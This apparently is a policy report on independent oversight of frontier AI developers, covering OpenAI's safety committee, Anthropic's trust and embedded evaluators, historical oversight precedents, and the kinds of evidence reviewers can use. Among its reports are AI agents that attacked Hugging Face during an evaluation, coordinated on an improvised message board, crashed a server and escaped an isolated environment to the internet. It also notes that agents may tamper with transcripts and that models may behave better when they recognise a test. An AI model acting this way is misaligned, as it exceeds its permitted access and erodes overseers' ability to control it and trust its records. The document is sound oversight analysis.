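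The uncertainty had practical consequences in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. A committee briefed mainly before major releases could easily have heard about none of these testing decisions in time.

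OpenAI's policies differ in how far they cover models used inside the company. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with Californian and European law, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The older Preparedness Framework also applies to internally deployed models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. If OpenAI adopts this rule, the SSC would have something to review before training resumes, much as it now has before a launch.

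### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The five committee members named in OpenAI's announcements are Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

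Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. This appears to satisfy Delaware's requirement that at least two Foundation directors be off that board within a year of the restructuring. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director in addition to the SSC's chair, so a newly appointed director might not count under a strict reading.

When Christiano joined, he was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company made the model. The footnote does not limit his work for the SSC.

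In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these numbers were subjective. He said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

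Christiano brings knowledge that a board often lacks. When managers tell a committee that a monitoring system works, the committee needs someone who knows which follow-up question would expose a gap. Kolter could already do some of this, and a second specialist makes the committee less likely to accept a briefing that nobody understood, though expertise does not help with incidents that the briefing omits.

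### What the committee has done

The public record connects the SSC to some important decisions and leaves its part in others unknown.

| Decision | Documented part of the SSC |
|---|---|
| Launch of o1, September 2024 | Reviewed the launch criteria and the results of safety evaluations |
| Releases of two models that Kolter did not name, before May 2026 | Formally requested delays |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, summer 2026 | OpenAI said the SSC would oversee it |
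| Pause in some training and evaluation, August 2026 | Not established |
| Eleven-day pause in training, September 2026 | Not established |
| Decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Not established |

The review of o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, is weaker evidence for the independent committee than it seems. OpenAI said on 16 September 2024, one day after the board passed its resolution, that the review was already complete. The first committee, which included Altman and the five employees, therefore probably did most of it.

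Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is better evidence. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had delayed a model before its final review. He reported no pushback. The committee can therefore delay a model without a formal vote by requesting data, which also leaves it better informed.

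In his testimony, Kolter did not identify the models or the reasons for the delays. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the SSC's authority, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept. A case in which the SSC held back a model over strong objections would be more informative.

The pauses of 2026 mostly affected training. In August OpenAI paused some work after preliminary findings that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September another model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three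 minutes later. The company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, uses "we" in describing both the pause in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The word could include the SSC or mean only the executives. The same document says that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the SSC has oversight. An outsider cannot tell from "may" which determinations must reach either body.

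The lack of a documented role for the SSC is most puzzling in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the committee has the power to hold back a release. Still, the missing record is poor evidence that the committee did nothing. Boards normally keep their deliberations private, and the two earlier delays became public only because Kolter had to testify.

### Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

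Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it has no direct power over releases. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The number of directors it can elect grows with time and with the money the company raises, and was to reach a majority of the board within four years. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, to the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

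Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects them from dismissal by the chief executive. Most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the trust and its powers without it. Anthropic called this a failsafe and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but its 2023 account gave no percentages. Such a provision is defensible because Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment, and somebody needs to be able to correct a design that fails. But it also means that if the trustees' directors repeatedly put safety ahead of profit, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as investors tolerated it.

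The trust's special shares entitle it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, also required managers to share some deployment decisions, and the reports behind them, with the board and the trust before going ahead. Both provisions give the trust documents that the company has written, but neither lets it search the company's records. A director elected by the trust can do more, because Delaware law lets directors inspect the company's books, although someone must first suspect that there is something to find.

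The Responsible Scaling Officer is a manager who makes sure that Anthropic follows this policy. Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder, took over the role in 2024. That year's policy made the officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions, receiving reports of possible violations, and promptly telling the board about violations that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Under the policy, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient.

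Such an officer sees far more of actual practice than a trustee does and can act the same day. But Kaplan is a co-founder who helps run the company, so the role is not independent in the sense used here. The board and the trust also depend largely on a member of management to tell them about violations that management may have committed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, senior executives chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from future systems. The 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework lists both among the bodies that may review the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. For some of those levels, the company may not make the model generally available until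 such a body has accepted the safety argument for it. The councils can therefore block a release, but their members come from inside the company, and an executive who disagreed could take the dispute up the same management hierarchy.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025, research and product teams assess a model's remaining risk, and a leadership team then decides whether to approve the model, require more safeguards or ask for further tests. Meta's Oversight Board, which has outside members and its own trust fund, deals with content on Meta's social networks and has no authority over the release of AI models.

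xAI's Risk Management Framework, also from 2025, assigns responsibility for particular risks to owners within the company. Neither framework sets up a body outside management that can stop a release.

The table compares the arrangements as the companies have described them. It uses the 2024 policy for Anthropic and the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Body | Placed under | Appointed by | Informed by | Can stop | Publishes |
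|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Leadership's briefings, regular reports, safety and security teams; the chair also sees papers for the company's board | Releases; training is unclear | OpenAI published its 2024 recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Management | Management | Staff who test models | Nothing alone; it advises leadership | At the company's discretion |
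| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Company notices and reports | Nothing directly; it can replace the directors it elects | Appointments, through the company |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | The company | Test results, staff reports | Training and deployment, with the chief executive | At the company's discretion |
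| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Management | Research and safety teams | Some releases | At the company's discretion |
| Meta's leadership team | Management | Management | Research and product teams | Development and releases | At the company's discretion |

The oversight bodies that see the most of a developer's daily work are part of its management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are further removed from that work and depend more on reports. The SSC comes closest to combining this distance with a direct power to stop a model, which is why most of the argument about such boards has been about it.

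### The argument over staff and information

When the attorneys general announced their terms, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control over the company "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since testified about two requests for delay, which are a modest record but the kind of evidence Weissman said was missing.

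Not For Private Gain makes a stronger criticism, which is about capacity. All the SSC's members are part-time. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but in September 2026 the campaigners could find no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. They also cite Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer accurately describes where the researchers work, but as an account of who is responsible for safety, it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets the Foundation's own committee overrule the company.

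The campaigners acknowledge that much of the relevant information is private. The SSC could have a few analysts on loan without announcing them, so the lack of visible staff does not prove that the committee works alone. But borrowed analysts would pose a problem, because they would later return to the managers whose work they had examined.

OpenAI's side has answered only parts of this. The company did not reply when CalMatters, reporting for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), asked for details about safeguards for the Foundation's independence. Taylor said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members, the board and the leadership took the risks. He is better placed to know than any outsider, but he wrote this as he was joining, before he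 could have seen much of the committee's work.

California sued OpenAI a year after accepting the SSC's powers as one of the conditions for the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated November 2026, names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control that matches a passage in Christiano's statement word for word, but attributes it only to current and former employees. No court had yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had published detailed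 technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Neither that reply nor Taylor's deals with what the SSC knew between May and July 2026. A list of the loss-of-control incidents, with the date the committee heard about each one, would settle much of the dispute. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on progress towards its mission to explain how it had kept the SSC informed. The agreement with California requires such a report every year but does not specify that it must cover the SSC. The embedded assessors are another possible source of information, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for oversight and disputes.

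The SSC's members could have seen from OpenAI's website that the Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability. By September 2026 the document was 17 months old, still described the company as it was before the restructuring, and contained no safeguards for critical models, although OpenAI had just placed Astra in that category. The company had said in August that it would update the framework. In 2024 it had given the SSC's members the job of approving its safety framework for launches. They may have pressed for a new version and met with delay, or they may not have asked.

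## How did earlier independent reviewers fare?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave desks in its offices to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Other precedents include the outside panels that DeepMind, Google, Axon and Meta set up to review the companies' conduct, and the inspectors the US government has kept at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The panels depended on the goodwill of the companies that created them. Government inspectors had much firmer access, but some of them missed or played down serious problems they had seen themselves.

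The table covers the four company panels. Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras.

| Body and starting year | Who chose the members | What it could see | What it published | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 | DeepMind | Anything in the health unit except confidential patient data | Two annual reports and the expert studies behind them | Ended when Google took over much of the unit's work |
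| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 | Axon | Products and plans that Axon brought to it | Reports on face recognition and number-plate readers | Nine of its 12 members resigned in June 2022 |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, since it never met | Nothing | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2020 | Meta chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the others | Disputed posts, and Meta's answers to its questions | Reasoned decisions and recommendations | Still operating |

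### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, founded a health unit in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. People were bound to worry about a Google company handling medical records, so DeepMind announced a panel of nine outside reviewers at the same time. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who came up with the panel, said he had wanted people who would "yell at us". Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, became the panel's chair.

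The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel worked under generous terms. According to its first annual report (2017), the reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement, set their own agenda and could speak freely to the press. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. The reviewers were unpaid, and their only obligation was to publish a report every year.

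The panel lacked the expertise to do a security audit itself, so it spent some of the money on hiring First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, the firm examined the app, the servers, the data centre and DeepMind's software development. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the full reports. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft Health whether it would consider doing the same. It answered that it had no need to, because it knew its software was secure.

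The most contentious question was about patient records. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. The panel commissioned a legal opinion, and DeepMind let the lawyers read its unredacted contracts. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only on the hospital's behalf and had not broken its agreements. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law, which is consistent with the panel's legal advice.

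However, the panel had not discovered the problem. The transfer predated the panel and became controversial after a *New Scientist* feature in April 2016. The panel also had no role in reviewing the hospital, where the regulator found the breach. An oversight body that covers one company can report accurately on that company and still omit the most serious failing in a project.

Full access also did not guarantee that every reviewer understood the technology. Quartz reported from the panel's press briefing that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. They were clearer in their written report, where they explained that Streams did not yet use machine learning.

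In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for judging the company and asked how DeepMind Health planned to make money. It also questioned a promise on DeepMind Health's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". One research project was going to use Google's cloud storage, which some people might see as a breach. More importantly, the reviewers asked what would happen if new managers arrived, or if Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break its promises. They recommended finding ways to make public commitments survive such changes.

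Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind (2019) confirmed the following September that its health team had joined Google Health. The panel had correctly identified the weakness that would end its work, but it could only recommend a remedy. Huppert attributes the panel's end to the reorganisation and says that neither Google Health nor the researchers who stayed at DeepMind adopted an equivalent. His explanation is compatible with that in Techzine's *Google also disbanded AI watchdog focused on health care*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal* in reporting that panel members and Google Health disagreed about the panel's effectiveness.

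The panel was also becoming less independent. In 2018 the reviewers proposed a fee of £6,157 a year each, because their workload had grown too much for unpaid service to be sustainable. Rules agreed at the same time let the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative nominate new members, but gave DeepMind's head of applied AI the final say. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These concessions were modest, and a right of reply is reasonable, but DeepMind's control over appointments would have mattered more as the original members left.

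Huppert calls the outcome "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with improving how DeepMind Health gathered clinical evidence and involved patients. He thinks it failed to show the public that the company was trustworthy, partly because it had too little time. He also found that having no confidentiality agreement had an unexpected drawback. The reviewers could learn anything about DeepMind Health, but they couldn't learn about matters at Alphabet that required a non-disclosure agreement, and their biggest worry was what Alphabet might do.

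### Google's advisory council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. One member resigned within days, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

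The council is little evidence of whether outside review works, because it never reviewed anything, but it does show a problem with appointments. Google had tried to include a range of political views, and its staff saw one appointment as an endorsement of that member's views. A company that picks its own reviewers has to defend each choice, and Google found it easier to abandon the whole council.

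Axon's AI ethics board achieved much more. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. This limited Axon commercially, because it sold cameras to police forces across the United States.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of Taser-armed drones. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser-armed drones for schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had just rejected. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the 12 members announced their resignations the next day.

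The public reaction and the threat of resignations probably helped to stop the drones. But a reviewer can resign only once, and resigning leaves the company with fewer critics. Axon later set up a different advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. The old board had objected partly because the technology was unreliable, so Axon did not necessarily act in bad faith by making a new decision six years later, but it was free to decide for itself when the objection no longer applied.

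### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer, and its legal structure is one reason. In 2019, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so it could not withdraw that money after an unwelcome decision. It later added more. The board decides whether particular posts should be allowed on Meta's platforms, and Meta has agreed to be bound by those decisions. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly.

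In July 2026 two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, set out three conditions for effective oversight of AI companies:

1. The overseers must be independent and representative. Some of their decisions should bind the company, and the company should have to answer their recommendations publicly. They should control their own membership, come from different regions and cultures, and have funding that the company cannot take back.
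2. They need standards that the company cannot change whenever it is convenient. These could be commitments that the company has already made, or an outside source such as international human rights law.
3. They must be open about what they decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part. These are the board's own figures, and "in part" could mean anything from slight to nearly full adoption. Yoshino and Lemos apply the same conditions to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board, and criticise the trust for operating in "near-total opacity".

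None of their three conditions concerns access to internal information. That makes sense for a body that mainly judges posts, since the post itself is the main evidence in each case. But lack of information has caused the board serious trouble. In 2021 it asked Facebook, as Meta was then called, about cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company enforced its rules. Facebook told the board the system affected only a small number of decisions. Documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, then showed that it covered millions of users. In October 2021 the board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

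The board's most important correction therefore came from a whistleblower. An AI oversight body would face this problem more often, because people outside the company can rarely see evidence about a training run or a skipped test.

The Oversight Board's decisions on posts are binding, but they also leave Meta free to change its rules. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful content. The board criticised the announcement that April as hasty and a departure from Meta's normal procedure, but the new rules were already in force. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is similarly limited if its authority covers releases but not training, because decisions made during training shape the models it later has to judge.

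### Inspectors at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can inspect a plant without the owner's invitation. Its rules require owners to provide office space and to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The wording is close to what AI developers now call employee-like access, but federal regulation guarantees the NRC inspectors' access. The plant must also ensure that its staff do not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

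An operating plant normally has at least two resident inspectors. They walk through the control room, attend planning meetings and read the reports in which staff record faults. Being there every day lets them notice things that an inspection arranged weeks ahead would miss, such as a repair that staff keep postponing. It also gives workers many chances to speak to them privately.

All this was in place at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, when workers discovered a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water. The corrosion had probably been going on for years.

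The resident inspectors had seen signs of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that they knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air filters clogged with the same material. They did not realise that these could point to a major problem, so they did not fully pass the information on to other NRC staff, some of whom might have recognised the problem. Plant staff also had a harmless-looking explanation for some of the deposits, because joints above the lid had leaked before. This familiar fault made the warning signs look routine, as had happened with the O-rings on the space shuttle.

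NRC staff also told GAO that better reporting would not have led to immediate action, because they regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. This is more worrying than the inspectors' mistake, because training can help an inspector recognise corrosion but does little good if the people who receive the report have already decided that the plant is well run.

The NRC's managers showed a different kind of deference. In 2001, cracks at other plants led the agency to ask for nozzle inspections by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, persuaded the NRC to let it run the reactor until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed that. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement with prosecutors and admitted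 that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition.

The resident inspectors had the access they needed to catch the lie, since the deposits were inside a plant they visited every working day. But they had no one who could connect the clogged filters, the deposits and the cracked nozzles at other plants. An assessor inside an AI company may likewise see a strange log entry that only a specialist in another field would recognize as important.

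### Examiners inside large banks

Federal regulators also station teams of examiners in the offices of the largest American banks. Examiners can ask for internal risk reports, question traders and attend meetings with managers. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2008) describes one such arrangement at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises many of the largest banks. Specialists in complex credit products joined the teams at individual banks but reported to the risk division at headquarters. They had direct access to the bank's information and staff, but their supervisors were outside the bank team.

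The financial crisis of 2007–2008 still took these supervisors largely by surprise. In 2009, New York Fed president William Dudley hired David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to find out what had gone wrong, according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. Beim interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that his findings would stay secret, but they later became public.

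Beim's main finding was about the New York Fed's own culture. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, who often weakened findings by pushing them towards a consensus. Beim also reported that examiners were demoralised when banks complained about them and senior managers did not back them up (quoted in CU Times, 2014). Some of the people he interviewed blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training.

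Examiners also had a practical reason to be polite. Bloomberg News reported that they relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and that many believed "a non-confrontational style" helped. That belief was reasonable, because an examiner may have a legal right to every document in the bank but still need someone to mention that an important one exists. A banker who feels under attack can answer each question accurately and volunteer nothing. So the longer an examiner depends on friendly sources, the more they seem to risk by asking a tough question.

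Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of a drive to recruit specialists, and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her view. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

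She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014. In one recording, examiners discuss a meeting where they had questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. One of them worries that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Direct evidence of this kind of reasoning is rare, and the examiner's worry matches what Beim's interviewees had described two years earlier.

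The recordings show how Segarra's colleagues talked about the bank when they did not expect outsiders to hear, but they do not establish that she was right about Goldman's policy. The New York Fed said it had fired her only for her performance, and Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling the factual dispute.

Other weaknesses were unrelated to deference. A review published by the Federal Reserve (2010) praised the New York Fed's crisis management but found that it had postponed important parts of its supervision of individual banks to do that work. Resident staff are easy to call on in an emergency, and an AI company's assessors could likewise spend the months set aside for routine checks investigating one dramatic incident.

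### Does Anthropic's comparison with banks hold up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first cited bank supervision as a precedent in his essay of 12 September 2026. The company developed the comparison when it announced METR's access in October. As Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the argument, a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside to spot dangers before they reach the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admitted the parallel is imperfect.

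The comparison with resident examiners is a sound argument for placing evaluators on the premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Resident examiners serve much the same purpose. The two arrangements differ in what happens when a reviewer finds something wrong or the host no longer wants the reviewer there.

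**Legal powers.** American law lets bank examiners inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The examiners' agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its managers. METR has access through an agreement with Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an arrangement Anthropic can revoke is not a meaningful check. The basic objection is correct, though Gyges exaggerates in writing that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", since that takes a prosecutor and a court.

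Legal powers can also weaken without any change in the law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. She fears these policies will hamper oversight of AI risks.

METR has more freedom to publish than bank examiners do. Bank examination findings are normally confidential, and even the bank generally may not reveal them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Bank regulators can influence a bank without publishing their findings because they can order it to change. An assessor without that power has to rely on publicity, so any limit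 on publication weakens its influence more than it would a bank examiner's.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He pointed out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Krell's company sells security services, but the workload he describes is real.

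The numbers are less one-sided than Gyges suggests. Press reports in 2012 put about 110 federal examiners at JPMorgan Chase, which had some 260,000 employees, or roughly one examiner for every 2,400. Six assessors would give the same ratio at a company of about 14,000. Gyges says only that Anthropic employs thousands of people, so METR's team may well be larger relative to the company's size.

A high ratio is not necessarily enough. The 110 examiners did not prevent the "London Whale" trades, which cost JPMorgan about $6 billion in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the trading unit years earlier but had not carried out their planned examinations. Headcount is also less informative at an AI company, where thousands of automated agents may produce records that someone ought to check.

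The support available to the team may matter more than its size. A bank examiner can consult specialists elsewhere in the agency. METR had about 35 employees in total, according to Gyges. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team learns. Anthropic has good reasons to limit who learns its secrets. But at Davis-Besse, the inspectors' findings never reached the colleagues most likely to understand them, and strict limits on what the six team members can share could have the same result.

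Regulators rotate inspectors to try to keep them from growing too close to the companies they oversee. The NRC generally keeps a resident inspector at one plant for no more than seven years, and federal bank regulators reassign lead examiners after about five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw. Bloomberg News reported that a plan to reduce the risk of banks winning over their examiners was dropped under President Trump.

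Moving people can also make a team lose knowledge. The inspector general's review of the London Whale case found that the New York Fed's team had lost much of its knowledge of the trading unit through turnover. METR's team has only six people, so one departure could take away the only person who understood a particular training process.

Rotating staff would also help less at METR than at a bank regulator. METR acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Replacing one METR researcher with another would leave many of those ties in place. Anthropic could instead rotate whole organisations. It says it is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, but few outside groups have the technical skill, and even fewer also have no links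 to Anthropic.

A bank cannot choose which examiners the government sends, but it has some influence over which agency supervises it. Countrywide, a mortgage lender that nearly collapsed in the financial crisis, switched in 2007 to a regulator widely seen as more lenient. Anthropic chose its own reviewer, METR. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Bank regulators draw much of their income from the companies they supervise, but those fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold them if it dislikes a finding.

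DeepMind Health's panel resembles METR more closely than any bank examiner does. In both cases the company chose respected outsiders, gave them wide access, let them publish criticism and kept the power to end the arrangement. But DeepMind's reviewers accepted no duty of secrecy, so they could not learn what was happening at Alphabet. METR's team has signed binding confidentiality agreements and sees far more of Anthropic's work. In exchange, Anthropic can keep some of what the team learns out of METR's reports.

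## What evidence shows actual practice, and how much must be checked?

An assessor working inside an AI company can open far more records than anyone could read. They have to decide which kinds of record to trust, and how many to check before they can treat a lack of problems as evidence.

### Nine kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence in the table can show something about actual practice that a formal policy leaves out, but each also has a weakness, often because of who produces or stores it.

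| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident tickets | What went wrong, when staff noticed and how they responded | Staff file tickets only for problems they recognise, and may grade serious ones as minor | The team that files and grades them |
| Exception and waiver records | Who got out of following a rule, who approved it and when the permission expires | Informal workarounds leave no record | The managers who grant exceptions |
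| Monitoring logs | How often a safeguard actually ran | Activity that bypasses the monitor never appears | The engineers who configure the logging |
| Transcripts of AI agents | What an agent did at each step, often with its written reasoning | Parts may be missing, and agents can tamper with them | The company, and sometimes the agents |
| Evaluation results with dates | Whether a test came before the decision that relied on it, and which version of the model staff tested | Staff can report the best of several runs | The evaluation team |
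| Internal chat | What people knew, and objections that never reached a formal document | Jokes can look like decisions, and people discuss sensitive matters by phone instead | The company, which decides how long to keep messages |
| Private interviews | Why staff depart from a rule, and which records to ask for | People forget, or protect themselves and their colleagues | The interviewee, and whoever sets the terms |
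| Direct observation | How staff apply a rule when they are in a hurry | People are more careful when someone is watching | Whoever arranges the visit |
| The reviewer's own tests | Whether a safeguard works, without relying on the company's results | A model may recognise the test and behave better | The reviewer, within limits the company sets |

Tickets and waivers are the quickest to read, because staff have already described the problem. But they cover only what someone noticed and chose to write down. In the fictional company described earlier, the engineer who exempted a code-testing tool from monitoring may never have asked for a waiver. A reviewer could then read every waiver on file and find nothing wrong. For the same reason, a team that files 40 tickets a month may be safer than a team that files none.

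Even a good test is of little use if it comes after the decision it should have informed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it published the argument, but the order of events supports it.

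Staff opinion can also carry too much weight. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this. People who work with a model every day are worth asking, but an outside reviewer who receives only the survey results cannot tell whether another 16 employees would have answered differently.

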